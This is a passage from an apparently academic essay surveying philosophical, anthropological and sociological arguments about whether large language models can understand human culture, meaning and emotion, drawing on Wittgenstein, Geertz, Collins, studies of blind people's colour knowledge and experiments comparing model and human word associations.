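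These results describe models from 2023 and are little evidence about current ones. The underlying contrast between imitation and innovation matters more, but it fits culture awkwardly. Yiu and colleagues mention that children often copy every step of a demonstration, including steps that don't contribute to the result. This is a mistake with a puzzle box, but it is how a child learns at a religious service, where the candle has to be lit with the right hand whether or not the left would work. Much of knowing a culture is faithful imitation, so a poor score for innovation would not show that a model had failed to understand a culture.

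### Library or librarian

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald examine whether the library comparison can explain what models write. If a model is like a library, its words can refer to things only because a person's words referred to them first, as with the words in a photocopied biography. They call this derivative reference.

Lederman and Mahowald defend the library view against the objection that models produce sentences nobody has written before. They imagine a program that swaps the names in a sentence for other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but still meaningful. Both the words and the structure of the sentence came from people. An LLM does this on a much larger scale, and if developers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. A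 program that picks single words at random might also print the sentence about Shakespeare, but only by luck, and Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence would then mean no more than marks left by the wind in sand.

Invented names are a bigger problem for this view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and give facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died when the Terror ended. Starlight is apparently Robespierre. Probably nobody had called him that before, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

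A defender of the library view can look for a human intention elsewhere, perhaps in the developers, the raters, the person who typed the prompt or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald see a problem with each. For example, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt. They consider the reader the most promising candidate, but a reader can also see a sentence in marks in the sand that nobody intended. The simplest explanation, they suggest, is that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. For anyone who thinks that theory might be true, the example is evidence that a model is more like a librarian than a library.

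The "Marion Starlight" case is only one example, and Lederman and Mahowald offer it as a task for others to study properly. The name could also be shorthand for the sentences around it, which describe Robespierre in ordinary words that have inherited their meaning. Even if the argument works, it would show that LLMs have beliefs and intentions, which they could have without understanding the culture they have read, just as a librarian can find the right book on mourning in Ghana without having read it. Lederman and Mahowald grant beliefs and intentions to rabbits and spiders, and they remain open to the idea that LLMs have no understanding of meaning.

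### Language without a mind

Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, agrees that models are cultural and mindless but doesn't think it follows that they handle language second-hand. His book *Language Machines* (2025) revives structuralism, the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's theory that a word's value depends on its place among all the other words. French uses "mouton" for both the animal and the meat, but English has "mutton" for the meat, so "sheep" covers less than "mouton". For a structuralist, the system of words comes first and makes it possible to name things. Harnad reverses this order, since his learner starts with things such as horses and stripes.

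*LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes Weatherby's claim that models "capture language as a cultural system, not as intelligence". Training compresses a huge body of text into relations among tokens, and each prompt draws a sample from the result. In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby calls the output real language, citing as evidence that neither people nor software can reliably tell it from human writing. He criticizes what he calls "remainder humanism", the habit of granting that a machine can do something and then insisting that people do it better or more truly. He counts Bender's appeal to the speaker's intent as an example.

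Piantadosi and Hill also found meaning in relations, but they meant relations among concepts, which a model might have. Weatherby means relations within the language, which nobody needs to have in mind. His view explains how a machine could write a convincing sermon without any faith. It is less helpful for deciding whether to trust the machine's advice about a funeral, because the machine can use the language correctly and still give advice that is wrong for a particular family. The evidence about language in general is also thin, since the book's examples are all in English or German, as Kirschenbaum (2025) points out in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*. Weatherby suspects that models favour present-day usage, and he describes what they hold as a slice through a recent state of written language.

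### What a new theorem shows

In an October 2025 interview, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler), the economist Tyler Cowen raised the most obvious objection to Gopnik's view. He said that models that reason before they answer were already proving theorems and solving problems he had just made up. Gopnik replied that people also write down the steps of their reasoning, and that a model can find patterns in those steps and reproduce them elsewhere. She asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knew more. She said she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world, and that we would see what happened.

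A year later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

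That proof was not in any library. Gopnik can still say that Claude recombined patterns of reasoning that mathematicians had written down, and a proof is not an experiment on the outside world. But if recombination can settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 160 years, the distinction between imitation and innovation is no longer much use for judging what a model can do. On an ability-based account, understanding requires success in new cases, so the proof is strong evidence that Claude understands a good deal of mathematics.

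Models also act now. An agent built on an LLM can write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else, which is a modest version of the perceiving, acting and revising that Farrell and colleagues reserve for intelligent agents. The comparison with libraries fits this behavior poorly. Bureaucracies are a better comparison, because a tax office also acts, corrects itself and does things that no single employee planned. But any understanding it has of tax comes through its staff, and it is hard to name a person who played that role when Claude understood the last stretch of the proof.

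For culture, the theorem mainly shows that "it is only a library" is no longer a good general argument, but it doesn't show that the model understands a funeral. In the terms of Chen and colleagues, mathematics and mourning are different targets. They also differ in how people can tell that an answer is wrong. Lean can reject a false step in a proof, however many people find it convincing. No program can check whether the envelope from an estranged brother is an apology. The widow may be unsure herself, and her sister may disagree with her. Taking part in a culture also doesn't usually require discoveries. A girl can behave perfectly at her grandmother's table without finding out anything her cousins didn't know.

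### A culture of their own

Models may transmit culture less faithfully than libraries, which lend out books without rewriting them. *Cultura Ignota* (2026), a paper for the American Sociological Association's annual meeting, compared how people and chatbots rate words on three scales that researchers have used since the 1950s: good or bad, powerful or weak, and lively or still. The human ratings came from North America, Asia, Africa and Europe between 1980 and 2015. The ratings from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini differed from those of the human cultures, whatever the place or period, and the paper's subtitle describes models as performing "alien cultures".

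The difference between the chatbots' ratings and the human ratings may have more ordinary explanations. The chatbots gave their ratings in 2026, more than ten years after the last survey, and word associations change in that time. A blend of many cultures would also differ from each culture in it, and post-training adds its own style. Differing from human ratings doesn't establish that the models have a culture in the sense used here, which they would have to share as members of a group. They do have one way of passing things on, since developers now train new models partly on text from older ones.

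Gopnik's view is consistent with some of this, because older technologies also altered what they carried. Printers helped to standardise spelling, for example, without the presses understanding the text. But a reader who learns about an unfamiliar people from a chatbot may pick up associations that neither she nor they had before, and she could not easily tell which ones these were.

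## The view that a culture is understood only by taking part in it

Many philosophers, anthropologists and sociologists think that people come to understand a culture by making mistakes among its members and being corrected, and that reading alone cannot replace this correction. Someone who learns about a people from a book or a chatbot can misunderstand them for years without finding out, whereas someone who lives among them usually finds out within days, because they laugh, look hurt or stop inviting her.

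### Rules and the people who follow them

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. Another instruction might not help, since he could misread that too. For Wittgenstein, 1004 is a mistake because people who count do not go on like that, and children learn how to go on by counting with others who correct them. He used the term "form of life" for the shared activities that a language is part of.

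Wittgenstein also remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain this using the example of a chair. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, and lions don't write or give lectures, so a language that developed among them would have no word that works like "chair".

The argument about rules is strongest against programs that run on rules, such as the restaurant scripts that Searle attacked. It also applies to etiquette guides. A visitor to Iran can read that taarof, the Persian code of politeness, requires her to refuse an offer before accepting it, and still not know whether a particular host means the offer. An LLM learns from examples of people using words, which is closer to what the pupil needs. An algorithm also corrects it trillions of times during pretraining, but only on which token comes next,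 and the people who wrote the text never learn of its mistakes.

The British philosopher Peter Winch applied this view to the study of other societies in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), which discusses the Azande of central Africa. To find out who had bewitched someone, the Azande gave poison to a chicken and took its survival or death as the answer. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard ran his household by this oracle while living among them and found it as good a method as any, but he still thought the Azande were mistaken, because there are no witches. Winch replied that this criticism treats the oracle as a failed attempt at science. The Azande held that witchcraft passes from father to son, which seems to imply that one proven witch makes every man in his clan a witch. They could follow the reasoning, but the conclusion didn't interest them. In Winch's view, a European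 who keeps pressing them on the contradiction is the one who has misunderstood.

Winch allowed that outsiders might come to understand a culture. In a passage that *Synopsis of Winch* quotes, he says we have "to extend our understanding so as to make room for the Zande category" of magic. He thought that birth, death and sex could serve as starting points, because they shape how people everywhere make sense of their lives. It is less clear whether outsiders also have to live there. Winch knew the Azande through the book by their ethnographer, Evans-Pritchard, so if he understood them better than Evans-Pritchard did, he did so by reading.

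### A twitch, a wink and a parody

The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz gave the best-known account of what such understanding consists of. His main example in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is of two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement in both cases.

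Geertz lists five features that distinguish the wink. The boy does it on purpose, to someone in particular, to convey a particular message, using a code that people in his society share, and without the rest of the company knowing. Where such a code exists, moving the eyelid on purpose is the wink itself rather than a second act alongside it.

A third boy thinks the wink was clumsy and imitates it to amuse his friends. His eyelid moves in the same way, but he is neither twitching nor winking. If he exaggerates too little, his friends may mistake the parody for a real wink. He may also rehearse the parody at home in front of a mirror. The original winker may even have been pretending, to make onlookers believe in a plot that didn't exist. A thin description of any of these boys includes only the contraction of his right eyelid, while a thick description also includes what he was doing. Geertz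 thought anthropologists should write thick descriptions, and he compared their work to reading a faded foreign manuscript that consists of "transient examples of shaped behavior" instead of letters.

When a wink appears in text an LLM processes, a writer has usually interpreted the movement already. A novelist writes "he winked" or "his eyelid twitched", and the verb tells the reader whether the movement was deliberate, which a camera could not show. Text therefore gives a model an enormous amount of thick description, but no way to check it against the people described. Geertz admitted that an anthropologist's account interprets what local people say, which is itself their interpretation of what they do. A model that summarises his essays is a step further from the behaviour itself. If he mistook a twitch for a wink, the summary will probably repeat the mistake.

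Geertz wanted to converse with the people he studied, in a sense that included much more than talk. He did not think that anthropologists had to become members of the societies they study.

### Learning from the internet

Harry Collins has spent some fifty years studying how scientists acquire knowledge. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he argues that learning from the internet is not socialisation, the process of learning a group's ways by living in it. A small child learns to speak at home and picks up a first sense of right and wrong there. School adds writing and some technical subjects, and a profession adds its own language and skills. A model starts partway through school, with written text, and misses what a child learns at home. On this account, it has no upbringing on which moral understanding could rest.

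Collins traces moral understanding back to infancy. He suggests that when parents call a rattle a rattle every time, a baby learns that the world is stable and that a statement can be true or false. Telling the truth then becomes the first part of a moral compass. A family can teach this because it shuts out most of the world, whereas a model is exposed to every opinion at once, and the cranks may have the most followers online. Collins doesn't attribute the problem to a lack of consciousness. He expects that a newborn who could miraculously read, and who had the whole internet but no family, would not form a stable picture of the world either.

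Collins presents the story about the nursery as speculation. Children in bilingual homes hear two names for the same dog and still learn what truth is, though each parent may use one name consistently. His evidence from models is also slight. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books, of which one did not seem to exist and two were other people's books with altered titles. Collins and three colleagues later attributed such fabrications to a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis, according to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026). Training that rewards a confident answer over an admission of ignorance could produce the same tendency, and developers could change that training without giving a model anything like a child's upbringing.

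Models also don't treat every opinion online as equal. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and all answered no. Collins and Thorne attribute this to the weight of published text, perhaps with some help from developers.

### Judgements that never reach print

Scientists settled the question about vaccines years ago, and their conclusion is widely repeated online. Collins and Thorne expect models to do worse where experts have not written down their judgement. Their main example comes from physicists who use lasers and mirrors to look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Collins once sent several of them a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of the detectors. One called it "professionally done" and said the professor knew how to write a scientific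 paper. The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

Collins combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field into a list of eight reasons. For example, the physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, and the journal's contributors cited one another too much. The paper also resembled a familiar but outdated kind of attack on relativity, and something about the style was wrong. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to one another in small groups.

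*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a similar case. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field who had lost his credibility, published a paper that looked entirely respectable. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. In 2015 the paper still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to any model, so their contrast between models and physicists is an argument, not an experimental result. They also concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from print alone, and a related test suggests that it can. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) loaded ten fringe papers on each of two physics topics into customised versions of GPT-5.1. They told them to treat the papers as authoritative and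 not to compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. The customised versions scored close to zero, while plain GPT-5.1 mostly scored between 7 and 9.

The low marks show how easily someone can get a fluent model to promote cranks' ideas. They don't show that the model judged badly, because it was following instructions. The marks for plain GPT-5.1 are better evidence about understanding, and they suggest that much of what physicists settle by talking is eventually published.

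It can take a while, however. In the early days of one type of gas laser, physicists who worked from a circuit diagram would naturally stand a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had talked with a successful team tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This worked because it kept one lead short, but people could copy the habit without knowing that, and the explanation became widely known only later. Some of what a girl learns at her grandmother's table may be like this habit. Her family does it and passes it on, and nobody has ever needed to explain it.

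Models may be able to learn such habits even if nobody has written them down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that LLMs can find unstated patterns in experts' recorded decisions and turn them into steps that help novices. But this requires records of what people do, and few families keep such records of their dinners.

Collins and Thorne altered a famous puzzle to see how models handle a question that nobody has discussed. In the original, a game-show host puts a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to B, because the first choice had only a one in three chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players have survived an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models on the panel advised switching.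 All ten people whose replies Collins and Thorne counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the original solution. They also predict that models will soon get the puzzle right because people will have discussed it in print. If they attribute every success to published discussion, no success can count as understanding. But one of Collins's trials is hard to explain that way. ChatGPT had once missed the point of a version with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car. After ChatGPT had learned to handle that version, Collins invented another, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and it answered perfectly. He and Thorne admit that how ChatGPT did this "remains a puzzle".

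Collins and Thorne claim more broadly that models fail as soon as people ask a new kind of question that the written record does not discuss. That is hard to reconcile with the results LLMs have achieved in mathematics. Collins and Thorne do allow for machine discoveries in sciences where everyone accepts the same procedures. Mathematics may meet that condition, but a family quarrel over a wedding does not.

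### Passing as a physicist

The best evidence that people can understand a practice without taking part in it comes from Collins himself. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to nearly every conference on gravitational-wave physics and talked physics with the physicists over coffee and meals. He could not do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper. He calls what he gained interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it.

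In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues tested the idea with imitation games, in which a person tries to pass as a member of another group. In Collins's test, a physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought he was the physicist.

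By 2015 he was seeing less of the physicists and suspected that his expertise had faded, so he tried a harder version with eight new questions. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work also answered them. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists outside the field |
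|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The physicists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers. The outside social scientists could hardly tell anyone apart, which suggests that laypeople may be misled if they judge a chatbot by how expert it sounds. These were small tests of one unusual man, but they count against the idea that only practitioners can understand a practice, if answering questions is a fair test of understanding.

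Collins and Evans argue that a group needs its practices to create a language, but that an individual can learn what the practices mean from the language alone. They cite Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. They say that if people raised a lion cub that could talk, it could learn to speak about chairs as we do, even though its legs aren't suited to sitting in them. They ran imitation games with blind people to find the point at which talk is no longer enough to learn what a practice means, and were surprised not to find it.

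If this is right, taking part in a culture can mean taking part in its conversation, and an LLM comes much closer to doing that than to taking part in practices such as marriage. How close it comes depends on how far reading resembles conversation. The astronomer who did best in the 2015 test had relied on seminars, papers read for committees, and popular articles. This is the closest Collins's results come to comparing reading with talk, and it favours talk. But it is little guide to how well someone would do after reading the whole literature.

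One of Collins's own mistakes supports the case for learning by reading. He was asked what kinds of noise a future detector would avoid by being underground. He thought mainly of wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors, and he believed that the physicists had got the answer wrong. They had changed their minds during the previous ten years, because tiny ripples in the ground turned out to matter more. Collins missed this because he had gradually lost touch with the group, but he could have learned it from an article published in 2011.

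He felt another loss more keenly. When the detectors picked up a promising signal in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, only 20 of whom he knew even roughly. A few years earlier he would have known about 40 of them, and how seriously to take each one. When he told one physicist that he had found a certain argument very weird, the physicist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. A model could read all 104 emails and miss that, unless the man's reputation had also been written down. People have similar knowledge about which of their relatives not to believe.

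Historians of ancient Rome seem to understand something about Roman culture, even though they have no Romans to correct them. But they have lived among other people and so have experience of birth and death, which Winch thought could connect one society to another. Their success shows that reading can extend an understanding of human life, but leaves open whether reading can produce one in a reader that has had no life.

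The blog post *faking versus making* suggests that the answer may vary by subject. In mathematics, a reader can extrapolate from what is already written to important new theorems. That is harder in fields where authorities disagree and where a result can be true at one time and false at another. Customs are more like those fields than like mathematics.

### Whether training amounts to an upbringing

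Developers also correct a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Collins calls this post-training "retrospective socialisation" and describes the developers as surrogate parents. For example, an early version of GPT-4 answered a question about building a bomb, and OpenAI then trained the model to refuse it. OpenAI also sent tens of thousands of snippets of text to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled the toxic ones. Collins infers that Kenyans and Westerners share these judgements, and that people probably acquire them early in life.

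Ratings do resemble part of an upbringing. A rater who prefers one reply to another is somewhat like a relative who smiles at one remark and frowns at the next, and both can teach tact that would be hard to put into rules. But the rater need not belong to the group whose customs are involved, and will probably never meet the person who gets the reply, whereas the girl at her grandmother's table has to face the same people next week. Collins also worries about who decides what the training should teach, which matters most when people ask models for moral advice. He says the decision currently appears to lie with the wealthy founders of AI companies. Parents impose their values too, but only on their own children.

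Daily use can come closer to a continuing relationship. In *The relational reflexivity of frontier models*, Carrigan describes how Claude drew on several weeks of their conversations to explain its warmth towards him. He now thinks models are capable, in a thin and narrow way, of what the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati calls relational reflexivity. Donati had argued that they could not achieve it.

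Misunderstandings are a good place to look for this kind of learning. Pütz studied "repair", which is how people correct misunderstandings in conversation, and concluded that chatbots do it by using the other person's feedback, not by understanding what is going on. A newcomer to a country does something similar at first. She says the wrong thing, notices the reaction and tries again. But she can then use what she learned with other people, whereas a chatbot can usually use it only in later chats with the same user. She also hears her hosts correct one another. A chatbot talks to millions of people, but mostly one at a time, so it seldom sees them do this.

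Collins does not think these limits are permanent. He suggests that a machine that understood speech and recognised objects could be raised in a family, as researchers once tried with chimpanzees. He and Thorne also imagine a model that listens in on the gravitational-wave physicists, as Collins did. They think it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, though Collins passed the test without one.

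### Who makes the meaning

Another answer is that a model needs no upbringing because its users have had one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the user brings the background of shared practices and judgements needed to make sense of the output. A chatbot might give the widow several suggestions about her estranged brother's envelope, and on this view she does the understanding when she sees at once which of them fits him.

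That works for her, but less well for a foreign colleague who asks the same chatbot how to behave at the funeral. He asks because he doesn't know the culture, so he wouldn't notice a bad answer.

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) consider what people could do with LLMs, leaving aside whether the models understand. Large institutions mostly act on what they can count. A hospital tracks length of stay and readmissions, which reveal little about whether patients can live the lives they want. Thick descriptions would reveal more, but until now only people could write them, and there are too few anthropologists. Kommers and colleagues propose that LLMs could help write them. They see difficulties in preserving context and rival interpretations, and in combining the views of people who live a way of life with those of people who study it from a distance.

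One of their own examples shows where an LLM's help might end. In the Kula, a ritual exchange in the Trobriand Islands, people crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of the trades would not show that the purpose was achievement and social standing. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski learned this by living in the islands. An LLM could have helped him organise his notes, but he first had to be there to take them.

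Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) apply hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation, to generative AI in *Computational hermeneutics*. They describe these systems as "context machines" that interpret whenever they produce a text or an image, though not in the way people do. Because they hold that an output's meaning depends on its setting and that conflicting readings can be valid, they object to tests that score a model once against a single correct answer. They want evaluators to repeat their tests, involve people in them, and examine the cultural context as well as the output.

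The widow and her sister disagree about whether the envelope was an apology or an insult, but a standard benchmark would have to record it as one or the other. An evaluation of the kind Kommers and colleagues propose would show the model's interpretation to both women, and might do so again a year later, after the brother had come to dinner.

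## The view that understanding human life requires having felt it

A historian of Rome has never met a Roman, but like the Romans she has been hungry, jealous and afraid. Some philosophers doubt that a reader who had felt nothing could understand much of what people have written about their lives, and LLMs may be readers of that kind. Someone who appeals to experience in this way could be making any of three claims:

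- All understanding is conscious. A system that experiences nothing therefore understands nothing, including arithmetic.
- Only someone who has felt grief, love or shame can understand it, though other subjects may not require experience.
- Experience is the usual way to form an internal representation of grief or love, but another process could produce the same representation.

Someone who accepts only the last of these can say without contradiction that a model understands grief, if training has given it the right representation.

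### Whether all understanding is conscious

The philosopher Galen Strawson describes two men, Jacques and Jack, listening to the news in French. Both hear the same sounds, but only Jacques speaks French, so the broadcast is a different experience for him. Strawson calls the difference "understanding-experience" and holds that nothing can mean anything to a being with no experience at all. Jacques presumably still understands French in dreamless sleep, so the claim can't be about what he is experiencing at that moment. Searle's version allows for this, since he required only that a mental state be of a kind that could become conscious.

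According to Chen and colleagues, philosophers used to dismiss the link between understanding and consciousness, but some now defend it by appealing to imagination. A person who reads that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth understands this in a way. If she then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, she seems to understand it better, or perhaps in a different way that a being without consciousness could not.

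Some of what a person learns from seeing the Sun as a bowling ball and the Earth as a peppercorn can be calculated instead. The Sun has about 1,300,000 times the Earth's volume, and the cube root of that number is about 109, so the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. The rest is the jolt of seeing how small the peppercorn is, and it isn't obvious that the jolt is part of understanding.

Wittgenstein thought that such feelings can accompany understanding but are not what understanding is. A pupil learning to continue a number series may feel relief and suddenly say "Now I can go on!", but if he then gets the next number wrong, he had not understood. Nor would anybody say that a pupil who got every number right had failed to understand because he felt nothing in particular. Chen and colleagues add that people's sense of having understood something is an unreliable guide to whether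 they have.

Strawson could reply that he means something more basic than a flash of relief. But if all understanding is conscious and Claude experiences nothing, then Claude understood none of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that it and Levent Alpöge found in 2026. Someone can use the word that way, but then "understands" no longer helps anyone predict what a system can do.

### What the daughter has not felt

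Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The example supports the narrower claim that understanding love requires certain experiences, since the girl may understand arithmetic well without them.

Frank Jackson's 1982 story about Mary is the best-known argument that study cannot replace experience. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out, though he later changed his mind.

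David Lewis replied that Mary learns no new fact but gains the ability to recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. If he is right, the girl who falls in love at nineteen will gain abilities too, and they ought to help when a friend rings her in tears. Lewis thought experience was the only practical way to acquire such abilities but probably not the only possible one, because brain surgery could in principle produce the same change.

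David Hume had allowed a smaller exception more than two centuries earlier. He held that people copy their simple ideas from what they have sensed or felt, but granted that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from the shades next to it.

Novelists do something similar. Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War ended, yet *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895) convinced many readers that he had fought in it. He said he had probably got his sense of battle from playing football. A person evidently doesn't need to have felt the very thing she writes about. But Crane could start from a related experience, and so can the thirteen-year-old, who has loved her parents and may have lost a best friend, whereas a model that experiences nothing has no related experience to start from.

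Grief is a hard case for testing how far language can make up for the lack of a whole kind of experience, because almost everyone has lost something. Colour is an easier case, because some people have never seen it.

### What people blind from birth know

John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind man who was told that marigolds are yellow might repeat it and suppose that "yellow" named their texture.

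Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Kim and colleagues calculated how well the two groups' piles agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using an index that rises when people use fewer words and choose the same ones.

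| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted people | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, where they should have done best if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Nearly all the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers, but half said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was the odd one out in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of inference helps little with colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

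Bedny's group later asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of 54 objects. The National Eye Institute (2021) reported that people who have never seen a banana know that two bananas are probably the same colour, and understand why. Both groups also expected two stop signs to match, but not two cars, because the colour of a stop sign has a purpose. They reasoned the same way about objects the researchers had invented. Emma Barratt, who described the work for the British Psychological Society, thinks the knowledge almost certainly comes from language.

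Blind people also share some stranger associations with sighted people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind since early life judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

Locke was therefore wrong about how much of colour a blind person can understand. Language conveys how colours relate to one another, which things have them and what they are for. None of these experiments tests whether language conveys how red looks, and a blind person would normally readily admit that she doesn't know. Text-only models seem to learn some of the same structure. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* cites evidence that the way they arrange colour words internally matches how people perceive the colours.

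Grief may be easier than colour to learn about from text. People rarely write that elephants are grey, since anyone who can see already knows it. They write about grief at length because other people cannot see it. However, blind people learning about colour can draw on a great deal of other experience, including touch, hearing and having a body, while models learning about grief may have no experience to draw on.

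### How closely models match people

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) with people on about 4,442 words. In two earlier projects, thousands of people had rated words, judging, for example, how exciting a flower is, how much they experience it by smell and how much by moving their legs. Xu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions, then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as the people agreed with one another.

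| What the ratings covered | Comparisons | Comparisons with no sign that the model did worse than a person |
|---|---|---|
| Seven general features, such as pleasantness, excitement and size | 28 | 16 |
| Six senses, including sensations inside the body | 24 | 4 |
| Movements of five parts of the body | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on the senses and movement. This pattern supports the idea that text conveys less about smelling and moving than about other things. It gives much less support to the claim about love and grief, because the group in which the models did best includes pleasantness and excitement, which are close to the core of feeling. On inner bodily sensations, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another, while the other three models fell far short.

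High scores also need careful interpretation, because the ratings test what a model knows about human experience, and it could know this without having any such experience. A person born without a sense of smell, for example, could learn that people smell flowers and rate the word correctly.

A newer experiment, reported in *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), tests what models associate with abstract nouns when they aren't asked about experience. It asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties or associations for each of 293 nouns. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". When people did the task in the original study, about a third of their answers concerned emotions and other inner states. The models gave fewer answers of that kind and more words that tend to accompany the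 noun in speech or writing.

Chlapanis and colleagues then measured whether the same nouns drew the same kinds of answer from models and people. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while they estimated that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Yet when the researchers asked the same 21 models to rate words directly for emotion, touch, morality and other qualities, the best reached 0.76, against an estimated 0.87 for people. The models could identify which words people connect with feelings when asked, but seldom brought up those feelings unprompted.

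Part of this gap comes from post-training. The base version of one small model, Qwen3-8B, matched people better (0.45) than the version trained to be an assistant (0.36). The human answers to the 293 nouns also came from a study in German, while the models worked in English. However, a second experiment with a different list of words gave almost the same result.

Blind people show a similar pattern with colour. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind people who knew that bananas are yellow still relied less on colour than sighted people did when judging how similar two objects were. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people did. Perhaps experience affects what a person thinks of first more than what she knows. A model that can explain, when asked, why an envelope from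 an estranged brother might hurt could still overlook this when the widow asks for help with her thank-you notes.

### Other routes to the same representation

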